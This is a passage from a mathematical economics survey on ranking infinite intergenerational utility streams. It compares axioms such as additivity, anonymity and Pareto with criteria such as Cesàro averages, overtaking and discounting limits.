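The criterion leaves many pairs unranked. It cannot compare (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, …) with (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, …), although the first has a higher running total at every date, because infinitely many generations do better in each. It also cannot compare (1, 0, 0, 0, …) with (0, ½, ¼, ⅛, …), because the total of the later generations' gains approaches the first generation's loss of 1 but never reaches it after finitely many generations. When all utilities are whole numbers, gains cannot keep shrinking in this way, and the criterion is the same as the rule that Goodman and Lederman proved ranks as much as a planner can under their five conditions.

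Using a free ultrafilter to compare running totals extends the criterion to a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and full additivity, but nobody can write that ranking down explicitly.

### When finitely many generations count for nothing

A planner who wants a continuous ranking must weaken strong Pareto, and uniform Pareto, which applies only when every generation gains by at least some fixed amount, is the usual replacement. Combined with the two axioms, it has a startling consequence. Compare these streams:

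**u** = (0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, …)

**v** = (1, 1, 1, 1, …)

In **u**, the first generation has nothing and every later one is slightly better off than in **v**. If we transfer 0.05 from each of the next 22 generations in **u** to the first, the first has 1.1, the next 22 have 1.05 and the rest still have 1.1. By transfer indifference, this new stream is as good as **u**. Every generation in it has at least 0.05 more than in **v**, so by uniform Pareto it is better than **v**. Therefore **u** is also better than **v**.

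With a gain of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the planner takes 0.005 from each of 202 generations. However small the gain, there are enough later generations to compensate the first, so (0, 1 + *g*, 1 + *g*, …) is better than (1, 1, 1, …) for every positive *g*. As *g* shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (0, 1, 1, …) is at least as good as (1, 1, 1, …). The reverse also holds, because (1 + *g*, 1 + *g*, …) is better than (0, 1, 1, …) for every positive *g* by uniform Pareto, and continuity then implies that (1, 1, 1, …) is at least as good as (0, 1, 1, …). The two streams are therefore equally good, even though the first generation loses everything it had.

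The same argument works for a loss of any size and for losses to any finite number of generations. If the first generation had −1,000 in **u**, the planner would need contributions of 0.05 from 20,021 later generations. If a hundred generations had 0, the planner could compensate each of them in turn. Any two streams that agree after some date are therefore equally good, so a thousand-year famine that does not affect later generations does not make a stream worse.

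Sakai (2016), in *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*, reaches the same conclusion without additivity. In its place he assumes weak non-substitution, which requires that if the first generation loses and every later one gains by the same fixed amount, the result is at least as good. Starting from (1, 1, 1, …), the argument runs as follows:

- (0, 1.05, 1.05, 1.05, …) is at least as good, by weak non-substitution.
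- (1.05, 0, 1.05, 1.05, …) is as good as that, by finite anonymity.
- (0, 0.05, 1.1, 1.1, …) is at least as good as that, by weak non-substitution again.

Two generations have now lost nearly everything so that the others could gain 0.1. Repeating the process does the same to any finite number of generations. Together with uniform Pareto, this implies that a stream is better whenever all generations after some date gain by a fixed amount, whatever happens before then. Continuity then implies that streams that are identical after some date are equally good, and Sakai concludes that it is "impossible to respect finite generations". Such rankings violate the economist Graciela Chichilnisky's requirement that the distant future alone should not determine which stream is better.

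Nakamura derives weak non-substitution from the two axioms, using the transfers above. Conversely, if a change to finitely many generations never matters, then adding α to one generation's utility leaves each stream as good as before, so their ranking cannot change. A continuous social welfare ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and uniform Pareto therefore satisfies one-generation additivity if and only if it is unaffected by changes to any finite group of generations.

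In a finite society, one-generation additivity makes the planner weigh Ana's gains against Ben's, unit for unit. With infinitely many generations, the planner can satisfy the axiom by giving no weight to either person's gains. It no longer leads to a sum or excludes egalitarian rules, since the lower-limit rule satisfies it along with finite anonymity, uniform Pareto and continuity. Nakamura needs a further axiom, mean consistency, to exclude that rule and arrive at long-run averages.

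A utilitarian has good reason to resist the last step of the argument, where the gain shrinks to zero. The Basu–Mitra criterion also ranks **u** above **v**, because the first twelve generations have a total of 12.1 in **u** and 12 in **v**, and no later generation is worse off in **u**. But it ranks (0, 1, 1, …) below (1, 1, 1, …). This change in ranking when the gain reaches zero seems odd only if (0, 1.000001, 1.000001, …) is close to (0, 1, 1, …), and a utilitarian would not consider them close, because the total difference between them is infinite.

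An egalitarian may object to an earlier step, the ranking of **u** above **v**. Lauwers discusses an axiom, Hammond equity for the future, that favors a loss for the first generation and a uniform gain for all later ones only if the first generation remains better off than the others. For instance, it favors replacing (3, 1, 1, …) with (2, 1.1, 1.1, …), but does not favor replacing (1, 1, 1, …) with (0, 1.1, 1.1, …). Transfer indifference rules out this distinction because it does not take into account who is worse off.

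### Full additivity conflicts with strong anonymity

The lower-limit rule satisfies strong anonymity and one-generation additivity. It cannot also satisfy full additivity, because no transitive ranking satisfies full additivity, strong anonymity and uniform Pareto together.

The proof divides the generations into three groups, *A* = {1, 4, 7, …}, *B* = {2, 5, 8, …} and *C* = {3, 6, 9, …}. For any set *S* of generations, **1**(*S*) denotes the stream in which the generations in *S* have 1 and all others have 0.

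- **1**(*A*) is as good as **1**(*A* ∪ *B*), by strong anonymity, because each contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s.
- Subtracting **1**(*A*) from both shows that (0, 0, 0, …) is as good as **1**(*B*), by full additivity.
- Adding **1**(*A* ∪ *C*) to both shows that **1**(*A* ∪ *C*) is as good as (1, 1, 1, …), again by full additivity.
- **1**(*B*) is as good as **1**(*A* ∪ *C*), by strong anonymity.

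By transitivity, (0, 0, 0, …) is as good as (1, 1, 1, …). This contradicts uniform Pareto, because every generation is better off by 1 in the second stream. The argument does not use continuity or completeness, so leaving other pairs of streams unranked does not avoid the contradiction.

The chain fails at the third step if the planner ranks streams by their lower limit. The streams (0, 0, 0, …) and **1**(*B*) are then equally good, because both have a lower limit of 0. Adding **1**(*A* ∪ *C*) to both raises the lower limit of the second to 1 but leaves that of the first at 0.

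The conflict depends on rearrangements that move generations very far. The *k*th 1 occurs at date 3*k* − 2 in **1**(*A*) and at about half that date in **1**(*A* ∪ *B*), so a third of the generations have 1 in the first stream and two thirds in the second. The first step fails if the planner requires indifference only to permutations with π(*t*)/*t* tending to 1, because these preserve such proportions. According to Nakamura, Lauwers had already characterized a class of fully additive rules using that form of anonymity, so it is compatible with full additivity.

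A social welfare ordering can satisfy both strong anonymity and one-generation additivity, but only by ignoring most of the information in a stream. Sakai proves that an ordering satisfying strong anonymity, uniform Pareto, continuity and weak non-substitution depends only on a stream's lower limit and upper limit (the level that the best utilities approach in the long run). The additivity and anonymity axioms together imply weak non-substitution, so the result applies here.

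The stream (0, ½, 1, 0, ½, 1, …) shows why intermediate levels do not affect the ranking. Uniform Pareto and continuity together imply that a stream in which nobody loses is at least as good, so raising every ½ to 1 cannot make this stream worse, and lowering every ½ to 0 cannot make it better. But both changes produce streams with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, which are equally good by strong anonymity. The original stream must therefore be as good as either, and the planner is indifferent between giving every generation now at ½ a level of 0, ½ or 1.

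Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, combine strong anonymity with a utilitarian concern for the worst-off generations. Their main criterion replaces any utility above the lower limit of the stream with that limit and leaves lower utilities unchanged. It ranks (0, 1, 1, …) below (1, 1, 1, …). But adding 1 to the first generation's utility in both streams gives (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 1, 1, …), which the criterion ranks as equally good, so it violates even one-generation additivity.

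### Which defenses of additivity survive

For streams, each defense of additivity has to be matched with the form that it supports.

The defense from arbitrary zero points supports full additivity. If the zero of each generation's utility scale has no meaning, the planner can move all the zeros at once and has no reason to move only finitely many. Nakamura calls full additivity quite natural on this interpretation. Such a planner could not use the lower-limit rule, because moving the zeros of the even-numbered generations down by 1 would reverse the ranking in the earlier example without changing anyone's life. Basu and Mitra restrict their axiom to streams that agree after some date, which is also hard to justify on this view, since the zeros are just as arbitrary when the streams never agree. Their criterion doesn't need the restriction, because it satisfies full additivity.

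This defense is harder to accept if the planner also wants a complete and continuous ranking of all bounded streams. With uniform Pareto, every stream is then as good as some constant stream, whose value I call the original stream's level. By full additivity, the level of a sum of two streams is the sum of their levels, as it was for the equally distributed equivalent. Suppose one unit for a single generation raised the level by some positive amount *c*. By finite anonymity, *c* would be the same for every generation, so one unit for each of *n* generations would raise the level by *nc*. For large *n*, this exceeds 1, the level when every generation has the unit. So one unit for a single generation cannot raise the level, and again gains to a finite group make no difference.

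Nakamura uses the axiom of choice to prove that such rankings exist, and leaves open whether the axiom is necessary. Lauwers reports that additive functions that assign no weight to any finite group cannot be constructed, so some nonconstructive principle seems unavoidable. A planner who believes that the zeros of utility are arbitrary and wants an explicit rule must therefore give up completeness or continuity, or compare fewer streams. D'Aspremont warns that extending such conditions on information to an infinite future is delicate.

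The defense from combining judgments also points towards full additivity, because it doesn't limit the common part to one generation. The common part might be a permanent pension reform that benefits every second generation forever. But the objection that parts can interact is also stronger here, since a common stream can raise welfare in every bad period of one option and in no bad period of the other. A planner who cares only about the long run could accept the defense for a gift to a single generation, which changes no long-run pattern, and reject it for gifts to infinitely many. But an egalitarian who cares about each generation would reject it even for a single generation, because one gift can change who is worst off, as Ana's inheritance did.

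Of the three defenses, only non-interference supports the one-generation form in particular. It rests on the complaint of a single person whose situation changes while everyone else's stays the same, and no generation can make that complaint when infinitely many gain at once. Non-interference protects a generation from having the ranking turn against it because of its own gain or loss. But this protection means little if the planner also accepts finite anonymity, uniform Pareto and continuity, because then no single generation's utility affects the ranking. With strong Pareto the protection is real, because the planner counts each generation's utility.

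Both non-interference and the combination of judgments assume that generation 50 consists of the same people whichever policy the planner chooses. Asheim and colleagues point out that the Basu–Mitra criterion makes the same assumption, because it compares the two streams generation by generation. If climate policy changes who is born, and how many, "adding the same amount to generation 50 in both streams" may benefit one group in the first stream and a different group in the second. Nobody could then complain that her own gain had been counted against her. Moving a zero point would not justify adding the same number in both streams either, because the two groups could have different scales.

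The case for strong anonymity among people in the distant future rests on the same absence of counterparts. The facts that support strong anonymity therefore tend to weaken the reasons for full additivity, so the conflict between the two matters less than the proof suggests.

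## Long-run averages and other criteria for infinite streams

For infinite streams, finite anonymity and one-generation additivity permit the lower-limit rule, even together with uniform Pareto and continuity. None of these conditions connects the planner's judgments about the first hundred or thousand generations with a judgment about the whole stream. A planner who wants a utilitarian ranking needs a further principle that makes this connection.

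### Completing a stream

Let the running mean μ_T(**u**) be the mean utility of the first *T* generations in **u**. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (Nakamura 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, compares long initial segments by extending each into an infinite stream in which every later generation has the segment's mean utility.

Mean consistency: if there is a date *T** such that, for every *T* ≥ *T**,

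(*u*₁, …, *u*_T, μ_T(**u**), μ_T(**u**), …) ≿ (*v*₁, …, *v*_T, μ_T(**v**), μ_T(**v**), …),

then **u** ≿ **v**.

The planner in effect knows only the first *T* generations and assumes that all later ones will live at the average level of those *T*. If **u** is at least as good as another stream under this assumption for every *T* from some date on, it must be at least as good overall.

The lower-limit rule fails this test because it ranks (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …) above (1, 0, 1, 0, …), while mean consistency requires the alternating stream to be at least as good. The running mean of the alternating stream is never below ½, so at whatever date the planner completes both streams, the lower limits are 0.4 for the constant stream and at least ½ for the alternating one.

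Economists had more often completed both streams with the same tail. But finite groups have no weight under finite anonymity, one-generation additivity, uniform Pareto and continuity together. Two streams completed with the same tail would therefore always be equally good, and the condition would rank all streams as equally good.

Replication consistency completes a stream differently, by repeating its first *T* entries for ever. If the repeated stream from **u** is at least as good as the one from **v** for every *T* from some date on, then **u** ≿ **v**. A fixed-step version requires this comparison only at dates *k*, 2*k*, 3*k* and so on, for some *k*. Nakamura combines it with versions of anonymity and additivity for repeating streams.

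### From the axioms to the long-run average

The Cesàro average of a stream is the limit of the mean of its first *T* terms as *T* grows. The average of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is ½, and the average of a convergent stream is its limit. Nakamura proves that a social welfare ordering on the bounded streams that have a Cesàro average satisfies finite anonymity, one-generation additivity, uniform Pareto, continuity and mean consistency if and only if it ranks streams by their averages.

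The proof works as follows for **u** = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and **v** = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …):

- Lower every utility in **u** by 0.05. The result is **w** = (0.95, −0.05, 0.95, −0.05, …), and **u** ≻ **w** by uniform Pareto.
- The running mean of **w** is at least 0.45 at every date, so it is always above that of **v**. Complete both streams at some date, say *T* = 2. They become (0.95, −0.05, 0.45, 0.45, …) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …).
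- In the completed version of **v**, transfer 0.5 from the second generation to the first. By transfer indifference, the result, (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.4, …), is equally good. Every generation has 0.05 more in the completed version of **w**, which is therefore better by uniform Pareto.
- Transfers among the first *T* generations have the same effect at any other date. By mean consistency, **w** ≿ **v**, and since **u** ≻ **w**, it follows that **u** ≻ **v**.

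The initial reduction of 0.05 is necessary because mean consistency implies only that one stream is at least as good as another. For any other pair with different averages, the planner lowers the stream with the higher average by less than the difference, so its running mean still stays above the other's from some date on. If two streams have the same average, raising either by any fixed amount makes it better than the other. Letting that amount shrink to zero shows, by continuity, that each is at least as good as the other, so they are equally good.

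As in the finite case, the argument does not use completeness. Conversely, the long-run average satisfies one-generation additivity because adding α to one generation's utility changes the running mean at date *T* by α/*T*, which tends to zero as *T* grows.

None of the five conditions is redundant. Ranking streams by the first generation's utility violates only finite anonymity, and treating all streams as equally good violates only uniform Pareto. Ranking streams by their lowest utility violates only one-generation additivity.

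The average is also the limit of the normalized discounted sum as the discount rate falls to zero. If each generation counts δ times as much as the one before, and the planner multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − δ so that the weights add up to 1, the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has the value 1/(1 + δ), which approaches its average of ½ as δ approaches 1. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that this value approaches the average for every stream with a Cesàro average.

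### Does mean consistency presuppose the mean?

Nakamura notes that many rules other than averages satisfy mean consistency, in reply to the possible objection that the theorem yields averages only because this axiom already contains the mean. One such rule ranks streams by their lowest utility. Completing a stream with its mean never lowers its minimum, so the completed streams are ranked by the lowest utility up to date *T*, which approaches the lowest utility in the whole stream. Ranking by the highest utility also satisfies the axiom, as does ranking by any weighted average of the lowest utility, the highest utility and the Cesàro average.

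This shows that mean consistency alone does not imply averaging, but not that one-generation additivity is what excludes the alternatives. Once finite groups have no weight, a completed stream is exactly as good as one in which everyone has the running mean. Mean consistency then requires the planner to favor the stream whose running mean is higher from some date on.

Suppose that utilities are never negative and that a prioritarian modifies mean consistency by completing each stream with the equally distributed equivalent for square roots instead of the mean. Ranking streams by the long-run average of the square roots of utility satisfies this modified condition and the other four axioms. It satisfies one-generation additivity because a change for one generation does not affect this average either. The rule ranks (4, 4, 4, …) above (0, 9, 0, 9, …), because the average square roots are 2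 and 1.5. One-generation additivity excludes such a ranking in a society of two people, but with infinitely many generations, excluding it depends on the use of the mean in mean consistency.

The other axioms limit what can be used to complete a stream. For example, completing streams with their minimum would make (1, 1, 1, …) better than (0, 1, 1, …), which contradicts those axioms.

Replication consistency is less open to the objection because it does not mention the mean. If the planner accepts anonymity within the repeated block and additivity for repeating streams, the finite proof carries over, since repeating streams behave like finite vectors. Transferring 4.5 within each pair of generations then turns (0, 9, 0, 9, …) into the equally good (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, …), which is better than (4, 4, 4, …), so additivity itself excludes the prioritarian. Nakamura shows that these axioms, with uniform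 Pareto, continuity and fixed-step replication consistency, also lead to the Cesàro average. A utilitarian has a better argument here, but must defend additivity when the common stream changes infinitely many generations' utilities, which non-interference does not support.

### Derivations from separability

*A characterization of Cesàro average utility* (Pivato 2022) and *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (Li and Wakker 2024) reach long-run averages from separability instead of additivity. Both papers begin with streams of outcomes, such as kinds of life, and derive the utility numbers.

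Li and Wakker impose four conditions on the ranking of repeating streams. The ranking is complete and transitive, and rearranging the generations within the repeated block makes no difference. If two streams with blocks of equal length have the same outcome at some position in the block, replacing it with another outcome in both preserves their ranking. However much worse one block is than another, enough repetitions of some other improvement can make up for the difference. These conditions hold if and only if there is a utility function whose average over the block ranks all repeating streams. For other streams, a further condition ensures that the running average converges.

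Continuity is not needed, because having infinitely many generations makes it possible to measure utility even when there are only a few possible outcomes. Suppose a generation can be sick, well or thriving. If three thriving generations for every sick one, repeated forever, are as good as every generation being well, then being well has a utility of 0.75 on a scale with sick at 0 and thriving at 1. Mixing two repeating streams in the right proportion always gives a stream whose average is halfway between theirs, so there is always another average between any two different ones.

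A prioritarian who averages the square roots of well-being also satisfies all these conditions, since Li and Wakker let the ranking determine the utility function. Separability therefore supports averaging on some scale, but a planner who wants to average well-being itself still needs additivity or an independent argument about the scale. Li and Wakker's approach does have an advantage for a planner who believes that well-being comes in steps of some minimum size. If everyone gains, everyone gains at least one step, so ranking by the average satisfies weak Pareto.

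### Streams without an average

Some bounded streams have no Cesàro average. Let **d** consist of blocks of 1s and 0s that double in length:

**d** = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …)

At the ends of the blocks, the running mean is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3, 21/31, 1/3 and so on. It does not converge, but oscillates between 1/3 and values approaching 2/3.

Nakamura extends the five axioms to all bounded streams, building on the theorem in Sakai's *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*. An ordering satisfies them if and only if a continuous function with three properties represents it:

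- The function equals the Cesàro average wherever that exists.
- It is higher for **u** than for **v** if every generation after some date is better off in **u** by at least a fixed amount.
- It is at least as high for **u** as for **v** if the running total is at least as high in **u** at every date from some point on.

By the third property, **d** is at least as good as (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, …), because its running total is higher from some date on. The same holds for every constant level below 1/3, while every constant level above 2/3 is at least as good as **d**. The planner must therefore treat **d** as equivalent to some constant level from 1/3 to 2/3, but the axioms don't determine which.

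One rule ranks every stream by the lower limit of its running mean, which gives **d** the level 1/3. It is explicit, complete and continuous, and it satisfies finite anonymity and one-generation additivity but not full additivity. The stream **1** − **d** = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …) also has the level 1/3, but adding it to **d** gives (1, 1, 1, …), whose level is 1. Full additivity would require the levels of the two streams to add up to 1.

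If the planner replaces one-generation additivity with full additivity, then, as Nakamura proves, the ordering must have a linear representation *W* that always lies between the lower and upper limits of the running mean:

lim inf μ_T(**u**) ≤ *W*(**u**) ≤ lim sup μ_T(**u**)

Every such *W* is a Banach limit, meaning that it is linear, its value lies between a stream's lower and upper limits, and removing the first generation does not change that value. This last property holds because the running means with and without the first generation differ by (*u*₁ − *u*_{T+1})/*T*, which tends to zero.

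Some Banach limits violate the inequalities above. For example, a stream of 0s may be interrupted by runs of 1s that grow ever longer but are so rare that the long-run average is 0. Some Banach limits give this stream the value 1 because it contains arbitrarily long runs of 1s. Mean consistency rules out these Banach limits.

Replication consistency at every *k*-th date gives similar inequalities, with running means taken only at those dates. Nakamura describes these bounds as more stringent, but for bounded streams they are the same, because the running mean barely changes over *k* generations once *T* is large.

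To prove that a fully additive *W* exists, Nakamura extends the Cesàro average with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which relies on the axiom of choice. The difficulty is that some streams, such as **d**, have running means that do not converge. A planner could evaluate the running mean of **d** only at the ends of the blocks of 0s, which gives 1/3, or only at the ends of the blocks of 1s, which gives 2/3. But other streams have running means that do not converge even along those dates, so the planner has to keep narrowing the choice of dates for further streams, without end.

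### What the average ignores

The Cesàro average ranks (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) as equally good, which violates weak Pareto because every generation is better off in the first. The running mean of the first stream is about 0.052 after a hundred generations and 0.0075 after a thousand, and it tends to zero, even though the total gain, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit.

The average also ignores some infinite groups. Suppose that utility falls from 1 to 0 for generations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and stays at 1 for all others. Infinitely many generations lose everything, but they include only a thousand of the first million, and the average is still 1. A planner who accepts that finite groups do not count may find this harder to accept, because the losses continue forever.

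Like the overtaking criterion, the long-run average depends on the order in which the planner counts the generations. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has an average of 1/2, so it is better than (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …), but if the planner rearranges it so that a 1 comes at every third place, its average is 1/3 and the constant stream is better.

### Criteria that keep strong Pareto

A planner who gives up continuity and completeness can keep strong Pareto. The overtaking and catching-up criteria compare running totals. In the terminology of Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, **u** is at least as good as **v** under overtaking if its running total is at least as high at every date from some point on. Catching-up ignores a lead or shortfall that shrinks to nothing. Formally, it requires

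lim inf (*u*₁ + … + *u*_T − *v*₁ − … − *v*_T) ≥ 0 as *T* grows.

The streams (½, ¼, ⅛, …) and (0, ½, ¼, ⅛, …) both sum to 1, but the first has a higher running total at every date, by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Overtaking ranks the first higher, while catching-up treats the two as equally good, which fits better with the idea that only totals matter.

Like the Basu–Mitra criterion, both satisfy finite anonymity and full additivity. They also agree with the Cesàro average whenever two streams have different averages, since the gap between the running totals then grows without limit. They disagree with it only on streams with the same average. Catching-up ranks these by their running totals, so it places (1, ½, ⅓, …) above (0, 0, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, …). But it cannot compare **d** with any constant stream strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

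Overtaking and catching-up both rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the first stream's lead in the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Critics regard this ranking as impatience. A fixed-step version of catching-up compares totals only at every *k*-th date, so the two streams tie when *k* = 2. However, fixed-step anonymity conflicts with stationarity.

Jonsson and Voorneveld defend the preference for (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with a different criterion. They discount the differences between two streams and let the discount factor δ approach 1, so that **u** ≿ **v** if and only if

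lim inf Σ δ^(*t*−1)(*uₜ* − *vₜ*) ≥ 0 as δ approaches 1.

For the alternating streams, the sum is 1 − δ + δ² − … = 1/(1 + δ), which tends to ½ as δ approaches 1, so (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, …) by half a unit.

The half unit can be interpreted as missing compensation for a delay. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is (1, 0, 1, 0, …) postponed by one generation, with a 0 inserted at the start. Under what Jonsson and Voorneveld call the Compensation Principle, postponing a stream makes no difference if the inserted generation receives the stream's average. Here the average is ½, but the inserted generation receives 0.

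They also derive this level of compensation. Suppose that inserting *c* before the stream (*a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, …) leaves it equally good. By stationarity, inserting *c* twice does too. The stream that begins with *c*, *c* differs from the original only in its first two entries, so a planner who adds up finite differences must have 2*c* = *a* + *b*. This weakens the charge of impatience, because the planner would rank the alternating streams this way without giving later generations less weight. Anyone who still thinks the two alternating streams are equally good must give up stationarity, strong Pareto or the addition of finite gains and losses.

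Whenever overtaking or catching-up ranks one stream as at least as good as another, the limit of discounting does too, and it can compare more pairs. For **d**, the discounted average swings between about 0.497 and 0.503 as δ approaches 1. The criterion therefore ranks **d** above a constant 0.49 and below a constant 0.51, but it cannot compare **d** with a constant ½. According to the forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, Adam Jonsson later showed that the criterion can compare any two streams that arise from a Markov decision process (a standard model of repeated choice) with finitely many options at each step. If so, the criterion's gaps may matter little for policies that can be modeled this way.

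All these criteria depend on the order in which generations are counted. Asheim and colleagues designed time-invariant overtaking to avoid this. It ranks (1, ½, ¼, …) above (−1, 1, ½, ¼, …), because moving from the second stream to the first gives the first generation a gain of 2, while the losses of the others add up to 1 in any order. It does not rank the alternating streams, because infinitely many generations gain 1 and infinitely many lose 1.

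### Strongly anonymous criteria

The strongly anonymous criterion of Asheim and colleagues compares streams by rank instead of date. Asheim and colleagues put the utilities below a stream's lower limit in ascending order and, if there are only finitely many, fill the remaining places with the limit. The criterion therefore ignores how far any generation is above the limit. It compares two reordered streams by adding up the gains and losses, after transforming utilities if the planner is a prioritarian, and ranks one above the other only if the result does not depend on the order of addition.

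The criterion counts the loss to a single generation that falls below the long-run level, as in (0, 1, 1, …). But it converts (1, 0, 1, 0, …) to (0, 0, 0, …), so raising half of all generations from 0 to 1 adds no value. The Cesàro average includes that gain but is unaffected by the loss to a single generation.

The difference matters in a model of saving that Asheim and colleagues take from Ramsey. Each generation divides output between its own consumption and the capital it leaves to the next, and the Golden Rule is the capital stock that supports the highest constant level of well-being. If a society starts with some capital, but no more than the Golden Rule stock, their criterion selects a stream in which well-being never declines. In such a stream no generation is above the lower limit, so every generation counts, and no feasible alternative makes one generation better off without harming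 another. The society could also consume nothing until its capital reaches the Golden Rule stock and then consume the highest sustainable amount forever. The Cesàro average ranks this path as high as any other, however many generations consume nothing.

The table compares the criteria on two pairs of streams.

| Criterion | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) or (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | (0, 1, 1, …) or (1, 1, 1, …) |
|---|---|---|
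| Cesàro average | tie | tie |
| Basu–Mitra | not ranked | (1, 1, 1, …) |
| Time-invariant overtaking | not ranked | (1, 1, 1, …) |
| Overtaking and catching-up | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (1, 1, 1, …) |
| Limit of discounted sums | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (1, 1, 1, …) |
| Fixed-step catching-up | tie | (1, 1, 1, …) |
| Strongly anonymous sum | tie | (1, 1, 1, …) |

Many people would want the alternating streams to tie and (1, 1, 1, …) to rank above (0, 1, 1, …). Fixed-step catching-up gives both rankings and satisfies full additivity, but it violates stationarity. The strongly anonymous sum also gives both rankings, but it violates one-generation additivity.
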